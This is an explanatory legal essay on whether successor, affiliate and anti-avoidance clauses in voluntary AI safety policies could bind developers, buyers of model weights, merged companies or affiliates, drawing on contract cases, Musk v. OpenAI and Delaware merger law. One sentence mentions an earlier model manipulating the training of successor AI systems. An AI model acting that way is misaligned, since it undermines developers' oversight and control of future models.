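# Successor and Affiliate Clauses in Voluntary AI Safety Policies: Whether They Bind and What Would Make Them Bind

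## What successor, affiliate and anti-avoidance clauses are meant to do in a safety policy

A safety policy sets out how an AI developer will assess severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons, and what safeguards it will use against them. The developer writes and publishes the policy and decides when to change it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also have safety policies.

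A safety policy describes what one company will do with its own models, but companies merge, sell off parts, set up subsidiaries and move staff between them. Models are even easier to move, because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, are stored in files. Any company with those files and enough computers can run the model, perhaps without the original safeguards.

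Commercial contracts have stock clauses that someone worried about gaps in a safety policy may want to borrow. A successor clause extends a commitment to whoever later takes over the company, its models or its work. It is often worded as "successors and assigns", where an assign is someone to whom a party has transferred its rights or property. An affiliate clause extends the commitment to companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. An anti-avoidance clause forbids the developer to arrange its transactions so as to escape the commitment, and is meant to cover schemes the drafter did not foresee.

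In a contract, all this wording depends on an obligation that two parties have already agreed to, but a company writes its safety policy alone and can change it.

### Who controls the text

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8, 2026, shows how much control stays with the developer. Anthropic describes it as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for implementing the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees within Anthropic's governance structure. On a plain reading, the board has to consult the trust but can go ahead without its agreement. The policy gives the trust more power over two other decisions. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice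 of external reviewers, and for any Risk Report, its periodic public assessment of its models, where the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway.

Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect and to logging the differences, so the public may get no advance warning. The amendment procedure does not limit what the board may change.

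Anthropic also interprets the policy itself. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means, proposes amendments, and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. As checks, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The policy gives none of these people a right to make Anthropic carry out its commitments.

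The effect of a successor clause also depends on the undertakings it carries over. Some of Anthropic's are firm, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, but others are deliberately soft. Anthropic calls the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap public goals and "not hard commitments", and it states that it cannot commit on its own to the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also undertakes either to keep safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to report noteworthy departures. Even a buyer fully bound by this undertaking could drop a safeguard and report the change, though Anthropic adds that lasting changes should not significantly raise the risk.

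Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained the change by saying that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It kept some commitments to delay, but these depend on what competitors are doing.

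Smaller edits can matter as much to someone relying on a particular safeguard. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log that a May 2025 revision amended a footnote, which removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. The log also includes an example of reinterpretation. In 2024 Anthropic replaced a test specified in the policy without amending the policy, and later acknowledged that the text could be read as requiring an amendment. It had also finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy set the interval at six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic disclosed all of this itself and judged the risk minimal. Some later amendments tightened the policy, such as the April 2026 change that gave the trust power over external reviewers. Each time, however, Anthropic decided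 how to change a rule that applied to itself.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the February rewrite, an Anthropic insider wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always included a warning that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". A successor clause would strengthen that impression, but whether it would also make the policy more binding is a legal question.

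OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is also a "living document", but fewer people control changes to it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or someone they designate decides. The chief executive's office also appoints the group's members, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision afterwards but does not have to approve it first.

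Events in 2026 tested that arrangement. At the framework's Critical level, which covers capabilities that open up a new route to severe harm, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra had neared the Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, though a sceptic would also expect a developer to rewrite its rules just as a model approached the strictest of them. On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards, rather than redefining the threshold to exclude it. OpenAI was still linking to the April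 2025 update.

### What the current policies contain

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a successor, affiliate or anti-avoidance clause. Anthropic's policy does use the word "successor", but it refers to AI systems, whose training an earlier model might manipulate.

Both documents also lack a no-legal-obligation clause, in which the developer denies any intention to create enforceable rights. Anthropic's phrase "voluntary framework" points toward such a denial but is weaker, since it means that nobody forced Anthropic to adopt the policy. People also enter contracts voluntarily, so the phrase does not settle whether the policy, once adopted, binds Anthropic.

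Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a duty to review major contracts, such as "deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy, which is the closest the policy comes to a rule about transactions. This review could cover a sale of model weights if Anthropic treated the sale as a major contract. However, Anthropic specifies no consequence if the officer finds a contract inconsistent, and the duty applies only to its own officer, not to the buyer.

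Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both use "we" without defining which legal entities it covers. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover "Anthropic's models", and OpenAI's framework applies to, among other things, every frontier model "that we plan to deploy externally". If a newly formed sister company trained and released a model, the officers who interpret the policies would decide whether these descriptions covered it.

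OpenAI is more exact where a law requires it. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier-AI statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This document names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible in the EU, but it has no successor or anti-avoidance clause. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law demands. Anthropic also addresses statutory requirements in separate documents. A clause added to the voluntary policy would therefore not automatically appear in the document that a regulator reads.

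Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The policy describes a set of protocols that complements Google's wider safety practices. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists it as the fourth version since May 2024 and says the company will keep developing the protocols as it identifies new risks. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as thin because decisions still rest on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. The absence of successor wording in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies is not evidence about the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Finding out requires searching the current text of those three policies for "successor", "assign", "affiliate", "subsidiary" and "avoid", and for any sentence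 that denies legal effect.

### Four kinds of commitment

Whether a clause binds anyone depends first on the kind of document it is in. Wording that can stop a merger in one document can have no legal force in another.

Courts generally do not enforce a promise made for nothing in return. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a current example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the company "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees. He distinguishes such steps, which he hopes to "formalize" over time, from the legislation he proposes.

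In a contract, one side promises something and gets something in return, such as money, work or a promise from the other side. Lawyers in common-law countries call what it gets "consideration". A contract differs from a promise to the world at large because it has a counterparty, a specific person who can go to court and demand performance or compensation for the lack of it.

A charter provision is a rule in a company's certificate of incorporation, the document it files with a state to incorporate. The charter governs what the company may do and what rights its shareholders have. A court may undo an act that violates the charter.

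A legislature imposes a statutory duty whether or not the company agrees. The duty can cover a document the company wrote, if the statute requires the company to publish such a document and follow it.

| Kind of commitment | Who can change it | Who can usually enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The promisor alone | Nobody in court, with exceptions; staff, customers and the press can apply pressure |
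| Contract | Both parties together, unless the contract lets one act alone | The counterparty, and sometimes a third person whom the parties meant to benefit |
| Charter provision | Usually the board together with a shareholder vote | Usually shareholders and directors |
| Statutory duty | The legislature | The official or agency that the statute names; private persons only where the statute allows it |

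The last column depends on standing, a person's legal right to bring a particular claim. People whom an unsafe model might injure have the most at stake in a safety policy, but they are not the obvious claimants in any of the four rows.

### An invented example: Company A

Suppose Company A, an AI developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, has put all three clauses into its safety policy. The policy binds "A, its successors, assigns and affiliates" and forbids A to structure any transaction to avoid the policy. It also requires a safeguard that would delay A's next model, and the delay would cost $300 million.

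That is 3% of A's revenue, or about eleven days of sales. A could afford it, but it is enough money to make it worth looking for a way around the safeguard. It also gives a rough measure for any legal remedy. If A cared only about money and saw one chance in ten that anyone would enforce the clause, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion before complying became cheaper. If enforcement were certain, a penalty above $300 million would be enough.

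Four things might then happen.

1. Buyer B buys the weights of A's models and hires the staff who built them. A still exists, with its policy intact and not much left to apply it to. B never signed anything about safety. If B can skip the delay, the weights may be worth up to $300 million more to B than to a buyer who has to observe it, and A can ask for part of the difference in the price.
2. A larger company acquires A by merger. A's contracts, debts and employees end up under new owners, whose board may have its own safety policy or none.
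3. A's owners set up a new affiliate, C, which trains the next model on computers that A used to rent. A goes on following its policy to the letter.
4. A deletes the clause, or leaves it in place and decides that "affiliates" never meant companies like C.

Whether the policy covers the first three events depends on how broadly its wording can be read. The fourth is the easiest and needs no transaction. It can also come before the others, since A might delete the clause on Monday and sell the weights on Tuesday.

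Judging A's clause as it stands raises four questions. The first is whether the policy is a contract, either because someone gave A something in return for it or because someone relied on it in a way that a court would protect. The second is whether any obligation A owes passes to B with the weights, to the merged company, or to C, when none of them agreed to it. The third is whether A might still have to pay if the policy is not a contract, because the published clause misled customers or investors or because A was careless in dropping a safeguard it had publicly said it needed. The fourth is whether any frontier-AI statute requires A to do what it has published, and if so, whether that duty covers this document or only a different one.

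Someone who wants the clause to bind might move it out of the policy. A's charter might hold the commitment, though this leaves open who could block a sale or an amendment. A might sign a contract with a counterparty that has a reason to enforce it, requiring A to get B's signature, or C's, before anything changes hands. A government that has to approve a merger might make the safeguard a condition of approval, though it is unclear who would check on it five years later. A might also write the safeguard into the licence for the weights, so that any other user who runs the model without it does so without permission. Each option would require A to spend money or give up some freedom to change its mind, and A would have to accept this before it knew which of the four events was coming.

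## Checking whether the published policy is a contract

Suppose Company A plans to delete its successor clause on Monday and sell its weights on Tuesday. Anyone who wants to stop this, or to be compensated for the sale, has to show that A owed them something before the deletion. The most direct way is to show that A's safety policy was a contract.

In the United States, whether a published policy is a contract is mostly a question of state law, but judges in many states draw on the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a 1981 summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 24, a company makes an offer when its words or conduct would justify someone else in thinking that agreeing will close a deal. Under section 71, consideration counts only if the company sought it in exchange for its promise and the other side gave it in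 exchange for that promise. The other side can give an act instead of a promise, which makes the contract unilateral because only the company has promised anything. A published safety policy would have to be a unilateral contract, since its readers promise nothing in return.

Courts have applied these rules to older kinds of document that partly resemble a safety policy, including an advertisement, staff manuals and airlines' privacy policies. The results depend heavily on who is suing.

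### Whether the developer has made an offer

A company can make an offer to people it has never met. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in December 1892, the company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball, an inhaled remedy, three times a day for two weeks. Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and claimed the money. The company replied that the advertisement was sales talk, that it was too vague to enforce, that nobody can contract with the whole world, and that Carlill had never told it she accepted. The judges rejected all of these arguments. They held that an offer to the public becomes a contract with each person who does what it asks, even if that person never tells the company they accept. One judge gave the example of a reward for a lost dog, where nobody expects the finder to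 write a letter of acceptance before looking.

The judges took the promise seriously partly because the company had announced that £1,000 was in the bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". The advertisement was vague about how long the protection lasted, but Carlill won on every reading that the judges thought reasonable.

A developer could therefore not escape its successor clause by arguing that the clause addressed nobody in particular or that the word "affiliates" is vague. A better defence is that it never asked anyone to do anything. The smoke ball company named an act and a sum it would pay to whoever performed it. A's policy describes how A will run its own business, and does not invite readers to do something to qualify for the benefit. A could write a clause like the smoke ball advertisement. For example, it might promise $1 million to any paying customer who proves that A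 sold its weights without first getting the buyer to sign up to the policy. If A also put the money in escrow, few people would doubt that it meant the promise seriously.

American employees have won cases based on documents that look much more like a safety policy. One example is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985). Richard Woolley, an engineer, joined the drug company in 1969 without a written contract. About a month later he read its personnel manual, which he understood to mean that the company would dismiss people only for good cause and after a series of steps to help them improve. In 1978 the company fired him without taking those steps. It argued that the manual merely expressed its "philosophy".

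The court unanimously sent the case back for trial, holding that a jury could find the manual to be an offer. Employees who were free to quit accepted the offer by staying, and their continued work was the consideration. The court presumed that they had relied on the manual, so Woolley did not have to prove that he would otherwise have left. It judged the manual by how it would look to the staff, who had received a carefully prepared official document and no individual contracts. The company could have avoided this with a prominent statement that it was promising nothing. The New Jersey Courts' standard jury instruction for these cases, *Personnel Manual Creating a Contract* (1997), still tells juries to decide whether the manual created a contract before they consider whether the employer broke it.

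An AI developer that calls its policy a "living document" or a "voluntary framework" makes something like the drug company's argument about philosophy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put the New Jersey court's simple disclaimer in its policy, so an employee of either company could at least begin to argue that the policy is an offer. That argument is harder to make than Woolley's because his manual offered benefits to employees, including the job security that the court treated as what workers care about most, while a safety policy is mostly about models and the outsiders they might harm. Some provisions do concern staff, such as Anthropic's procedure for reporting suspected breaches anonymously. If a developer promised not to punish people who used such a procedure and then fired one of them, that person's case would resemble Woolley's. An employee who objected to the sale of the weights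 would have a much weaker case.

### Policies that courts have refused to enforce

Customers have done worse than employees. After September 11, 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for research on airline security, although its website said it provided only "relevant information" to car rental agencies, hotels and other third parties involved in a trip. Passengers sued, and in *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004) a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim. LWN.net's *The value of privacy policies* (2004) reproduces the judge's main reasons: the wording let Northwest decide which information was relevant and who needed it, and the passengers had not accepted any offer because they did not claim to have read the policy. Samson, in *Edwin Dyer, et al. v. Northwest Airlines Corp., et al.*, reports that the judge also relied on the usual rule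 that "general statements of policy are not contractual". A federal court in North Dakota reached the same result three months later, adding that the passengers had alleged no facts to show that the disclosure had caused them any loss.

Each of these reasons would also weaken a customer's lawsuit over a safety policy. Developers interpret their own policies, much as Northwest decided which information was relevant. Few customers read safety policies before buying access to a model. Not every court requires proof at the start of a lawsuit that the customer read the policy, but the customer would have to prove it eventually.

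The passengers' cases would have been weaker still if Northwest had used a disclaimer. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes a later case in which a federal court in California rejected a contract claim against Delta Air Lines because the airline's privacy policy expressly stated that it did not create a contract. The firm called it the first decision of its kind and was unsure whether other courts would follow. A developer could easily add the same disclaimer to its safety policy. Someone checking a successor clause should look for that disclaimer first, because a clause that binds "successors and assigns" means little if the policy also states that it is not binding.

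Someone who is not a party to a contract can sometimes enforce it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered such a claim in *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2009). Wal-Mart's contracts with foreign suppliers included a code of conduct that required them to obey local law on matters such as pay, hours and child labour. Workers at factories in five countries alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code, that only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that it pressed inspectors to write favourable reports. They relied on the code's statement that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspections, to monitor the standards.

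The judges assumed these facts were true and still ruled for Wal-Mart. Under sections 302 and 304 of the Restatement, outsiders can enforce a promise if the parties to the contract intended to give them that right. But the court found no promise by Wal-Mart to monitor anyone. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the code set out consequences for suppliers that broke the standards but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The workers could not sue Wal-Mart over the suppliers' promises either, because Wal-Mart had received those promises, not made them.

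This reasoning is a problem for anyone relying on the word "will" in a safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both write many sentences about what they will do, and neither sets a penalty for failing to do it. A member of the public would also have a weaker claim than the factory workers, who could at least point to a signed contract between Wal-Mart and its suppliers. A policy that a developer publishes on its own has no second party, so there is no contract for an outsider to enforce.

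### What the developer gets in return

Consideration is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. In *Carlill* the company argued that it gained nothing from people using its smoke balls, because it made money only on sales. Lord Justice Lindley answered that public use would build confidence and so produce sales, which was benefit enough. He also counted the inconvenience of using the ball three times a day as consideration. Developers hope to gain from their safety policies in a similar way, by winning the trust of business customers and attracting researchers who worry about the risks.

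But a hoped-for benefit has to be part of an exchange. A would like customers to trust it, but it sells them access to its models on the same terms whether or not they have read the policy. An exchange is easier to show with employees, especially if A uses the policy in recruiting. A letter telling a candidate that A binds its successors to its safety commitments, and inviting her to join for that reason, would be better evidence of a bargain than the policy itself. Evidence that she had read the clause would also help.

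### A promise the developer can change

A's most obvious argument is that it can amend the policy whenever it likes, so it has promised nothing. A promise to do something only if one still wants to is illusory, and courts do not enforce it. But the power to amend does not always make a promise illusory. The New Jersey court noted that management could change Woolley's manual, but thought this might equally show the manual's importance, since the company took care to keep it up to date. The court declined to decide whether an employer could use that power to take away a binding promise of job security.

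The California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) answered that question for California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would find them other positions if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would maintain this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. In January 1990 it warned that the policy might not last, and in October 1991 it announced that the policy would end on April 1, 1992. Sixty former managers sued, though all but eight had signed away their claims. Pacific Bell argued that it could end the policy even if no such change had occurred, and it did not try to prove that one had.

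The court agreed by four votes to three. Both sides accepted that the policy had become part of the managers' contracts, so the judges had only to decide how Pacific Bell could end it. They held that an employer can end a policy of indefinite duration once it has been in force for a reasonable time, if the employer gives reasonable notice and preserves vested benefits, such as pensions already earned. The employer does not have to give employees anything in return for the change, and employees accept the new terms by staying in their jobs. The court also said the original promise was not illusory, because Pacific Bell had to follow the policy until ending it.

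If A's policy were a contract with its employees, then under *Asmus* the clause would still be in force if A deleted it on Monday and sold the weights on Tuesday, because one day is not reasonable notice. Pacific Bell gave its managers nearly six months' notice, after a general warning almost two years before that. Anthropic's amendment procedure might give no notice. But A could avoid the clause by planning ahead. If it announced in January that the clause would end in July, and sold the weights in August, an employee who stayed would have little ground for complaint under *Asmus*.

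A drafter might try to close this gap by adding that A will keep the clause until some event occurs. Pacific Bell's managers thought they had such protection. The majority replied that a condition sets how long a promise lasts only if people can ascertain the event it refers to, and that a material effect on a business plan was too hard to measure. The dissenting judges pointed out that Pacific Bell had told staff the condition was no "easy out" and had never claimed that nobody could tell whether it had occurred. They wrote that, on the majority's approach, an employer's promise would be only as good as its desire to keep it. The dissenting judges read Pacific Bell's statements to its managers more accurately, but the majority's view is the law in California. A clause that lasts "while competitors maintain similar safeguards" looks as vulnerable as Pacific Bell's condition. One that lasts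 "until December 31, 2030" is much safer, provided the policy is a contract.

The answer also varies by state. Most of the state courts that had considered the question by 2000 agreed with California, but Arizona, Connecticut and Wyoming did not allow an employer to withdraw a binding policy unless the employees agreed. Arizona's judges worried that an employer could otherwise change the terms and fire someone on the same day, which is close to what A does on Monday and Tuesday.

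### Relying on the policy without a contract

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a promise can bind a company even if the company got nothing in return. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a court may enforce a promise if the company should reasonably have expected people to act on it, someone did act or hold back because of it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy to what justice requires, which often means compensating the person for what they lost by relying on the promise rather than giving them everything the company promised. California courts also require the promise to be clear.

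The developer's power to amend the policy also weakens claims based on reliance. Someone may reasonably rely on what a policy says today, but it is harder to rely reasonably on its staying the same when the developer amends it as often as Anthropic does. To show that Anthropic could have expected people to rely on its policy, a claimant could cite the insider's admission that the policy had seemed more binding than it was. Even so, claimants have a better case when a developer breaks a policy that is still on its website than when it changes the policy first.

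An employee who joined because of the policy has the most promising claim. Suppose an engineer turned down a job at $500,000 a year to work for A at $400,000, because A had bound its successors to its safeguards. Two years later, A sells B the weights without telling B about the policy, and she resigns. She has given up $200,000 in pay and can prove it with two offer letters. If A had paid her more than the other company offered, she would have no such loss. *Woolley* would not help her calculate the amount, because the court there suggested comparing what Woolley would have earned at the company with what he earned after it fired him, and A did not fire her.

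Even a successful claim of this kind would hardly affect A's decision. If 50 employees each recovered $200,000, A would pay $10 million, about one-thirtieth of the $300 million it saves by avoiding the safeguard. An order to keep the safeguard in place would matter far more, but a court is more likely to award money. Judges are reluctant to issue orders they would have to supervise for years, particularly when that involves technical judgments about what counts as adequate.

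A customer would probably recover less. A hospital might show that it bought a year's service from A for $1.2 million when a rival had quoted $1 million, and that it chose A for its safety policy. Its loss would be at most $200,000, and A will reply that the hospital got the service it paid for, since the sale to B did not change that service. The hospital will also have signed A's terms of service. Business contracts often state that they contain the whole agreement between the parties, which makes it hard to add a promise from a web page.

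Most members of the public have not relied on A's policy, so they have no claim under section 90. But holding back counts as reliance, so some less obvious claimants could qualify. A campaign group may have stopped pushing for a state law because it thought A's commitments made the law unnecessary. A rival developer may have accepted a costly delay because it believed A would do the same. The campaign group could prove that it changed its plans but would struggle to prove a financial loss. The rival might have lost hundreds of millions of dollars, but A would argue that a company with that much at stake should not have trusted a document that A could rewrite. People injured by a model can prove serious losses, but unless they acted or held back because of the policy, they would have to sue for negligence, which has different rules.

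Investors may gain from a broken promise, since A's shares may well rise if it skips the delay. An investor loses money only if the breach leads to something worse, such as an accident or the departure of key staff, and securities law covers some of those losses. Under section 90, a court would also ask why someone investing large sums had not negotiated a written commitment. A federal judge asked Elon Musk much the same question.

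### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest AI litigation has come to these questions. It concerned whether OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit, not whether it had to follow a safety policy, but Musk made a similar complaint, that OpenAI had attracted support by making a commitment about its conduct and had then restructured.

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $45 million according to Fortune (2025), or $38 million by AP's count. He first sued in 2024, in a California state court. Fortune (2025) describes that suit as a claim that OpenAI breached a contract by abandoning its founding aims. The suit also included a claim for promissory estoppel. Musk withdrew it and sued again the same year in federal court, where the case came to depend on whether his donations had created a charitable trust. Someone who holds property in a charitable trust must use it for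 the donor's purpose. A donor who relies on a trust must show that the gift came with that restriction, but does not have to show a bargain.

Musk had no document that imposed such an obligation. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had invested tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer replied that he and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had trusted each other. According to Fortune (2025), the judge said it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake".

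In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Courthouse News reported that she found no contract or gift agreement, only a series of emails, though she rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling the emails "highly suggestive" but writing that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up". There was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. A toss-up was not enough, because courts usually grant a preliminary injunction, an order made before the case is decided, only to someone who is likely to win. More encouragingly, Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* notes that although the judge was unsure whether Musk had standing, she signalled that the objection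 to the restructuring could have merit if someone with standing brought it.

The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk had known this, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On May 18, the nine jurors found in an advisory verdict that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the court dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with a claim against Microsoft for helping OpenAI. Musk had asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. Because Musk sued too late, neither the jury nor the judge decided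 whether OpenAI had made a binding commitment or whether a court could have undone the restructuring.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline passed was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Anyone citing the case should first check the Ninth Circuit's docket for an appeal.

The March 2025 ruling is more useful than the verdict to someone relying on a successor clause. Musk had written to OpenAI's founders personally and given them tens of millions of dollars, and his chance of winning was still only a toss-up. An employee or customer of A could point to a fixed, dated text, whereas Musk had to piece his commitment together from emails, but they would usually have less to support their claim in every other respect. They would also need a preliminary injunction to stop a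 sale the day after A deletes the clause, and to get one they would have to show that they were likely to win.

The time limit for suing could hurt claimants too. It depends on the kind of claim and the state, and often starts running when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the breach. If a developer logs every amendment publicly, as Anthropic does, it is hard for anyone to argue later that they had not noticed a change. A claimant who sees A delete the clause but waits to see whether B runs the model safely may be too late to sue A if B does not.

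## Checking whether the clause reaches a buyer, a merged company or an affiliate

Someone who cannot sue Company A, or who would gain little by it, may want to sue B instead, because B now has the weights and decides how to run them. A's successor clause cannot by itself put B under an obligation, even if it appears to cover B, because B never agreed to it. The US Supreme Court remarked in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty".

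A successor clause therefore binds the new company only if A already owes somebody an obligation and a legal mechanism, such as a merger statute or the new company's own agreement, transfers that obligation to the new company. The words "successors and assigns" can confirm that A meant an obligation to outlast a change of ownership, but they do not transfer it. Whether it transfers depends on how A and the buyer structure their deal, and the people who rely on A's policy usually have no say in that.

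### Mergers

In the simplest kind of merger, A merges into a larger company, D, and stops existing separately. If both are Delaware corporations, then under section 259 of the Delaware Code, *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025), all of A's "debts, liabilities and duties" attach to D as soon as the merger takes effect. This happens even if D signs nothing and A's contracts have no successor clause.

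Under the same section, people can enforce A's duties against D only "to the same extent" as if D had taken them on itself. So although "duties" sounds broad enough to include a safety policy, D can ignore the policy without legal consequences if A could. D also acquires A's rights and powers, so it can amend the policy as freely as A could.

Buyers often prefer a different structure, the reverse triangular merger, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes in *Delaware Chancery Court in Meso Scale v. Roche*. D sets up a new subsidiary, the subsidiary merges into A, and A survives as a company that D wholly owns. A typically keeps its assets and internal structure. Its policy and contracts also stay with it, so section 259 does not transfer A's duties to another company. As a shareholder, D is not normally bound by A's duties. D can, however, replace A's directors with people who will rewrite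 the policy.

The Delaware Court of Chancery considered this structure in 2013 in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH*, which the law firm Potter Anderson summarises. Roche had held a narrow licence since 1992 for a technology used in medical tests. In 2007 it bought BioVeris, which by then owned the technology, through a reverse triangular merger. Meso Scale, which had its own rights in the technology, objected that a contract forbade the parties to assign their rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without consent. The court dismissed the claim. The law firm BakerHostetler quotes the court's reasoning that mergers generally do not assign assets that "began as property of the surviving entity" and stayed with it. The judge added that Meso Scale could have negotiated for a change-of-control term but had not.

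Under the decision, if A's contractual promise applies only when A "assigns" or "transfers" something, D can buy the whole company without triggering it. A federal court in California had treated a reverse triangular merger as a transfer of a software licence in *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), but the Delaware judge declined to follow it. A drafter can avoid this uncertainty by expressly mentioning a change of control in the contract.

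### Sales of the weights

If B buys A's weights instead of A itself, B takes on only the liabilities it agrees to take on. Lawyers call that agreement an assumption. B has a reason not to assume the safety policy, since the safeguard would cost it up to $300 million.

New York's highest court applied a strict version of this rule in *Langel v. Betz* (1928). Two buyers had contracted to purchase Langel's land, and Betz later received their contract by assignment. He asked for more time to complete the purchase, then refused to go ahead. Langel sued to make him buy, but the court held that Betz had acquired a right to the land without promising to pay for it, and that his request for more time was not such a promise.

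Other courts find a promise more readily. Under section 328 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, someone who accepts an assignment of a whole contract normally also promises to perform it, although the American Law Institute took no position on land purchases like the one in *Langel*. A buyer can avoid that presumption by stating in writing that it does not take on the seller's obligations under the contract. B may not need to, because it is buying files and hiring people, and A is not assigning it any contract that contains the policy.

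Courts recognise four standard exceptions, in which a buyer of assets takes on the seller's liabilities:

- The buyer agreed to take them on, either expressly or by its conduct.
- The deal was a merger in all but name. Courts look for the seller's shareholders becoming shareholders of the buyer, and for the seller closing down.
- The buyer is merely the old company continued in a new legal form, usually with the same people in charge.
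- The parties made the deal to defraud the seller's creditors.

Suppose B pays A a fair price of $2 billion in cash, and A carries on as a smaller company. None of the exceptions applies, because B has assumed none of A's obligations, A's shareholders own none of B, and A has $2 billion to pay its creditors. A court might well have treated the deal as a merger if B had paid in its own shares and A had dissolved a month later, but well-advised companies can choose the cash version instead.

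Most cases on these exceptions concern money the seller owed, such as unpaid bills or compensation for injuries. It is less clear that a court would use the exceptions to make B perform a continuing promise, such as testing every new model before release.

California has a further exception for defective products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man had fallen from a ladder made by a company that had since sold its business and dissolved. The California Supreme Court let him sue the buyer, which was making the same ladders under the same name, although none of the standard exceptions applied. This exception might help someone whom A's model injured and who could no longer sue A, if a court treated the model as a defective product, but it would not let anyone enforce the safety policy.

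If the policy is a contract, a counterparty may still be able to sue B for interference if B knew about the contract and persuaded A to break it. If the suit succeeded, B would owe compensation for its own conduct, but it would not have to follow the policy.

### Affiliates

A's owners also own C, the new company they set up to train the next model. C has not bought anything from A or merged with it, and the law treats two companies as separate persons even when one owner controls both.

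The US Supreme Court explained this principle in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had run. The Court unanimously held that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's actions just because it owns and controls the subsidiary. The parent could be liable if it had abused the separation between the companies badly enough for a court to disregard that separation, or if it had run the plant itself. The Court also accepted that the same people often manage both companies, and that courts usually presume they are acting for the subsidiary when they do its work. Sharing a chief executive with A would therefore not be enough to bind C to A's promises.

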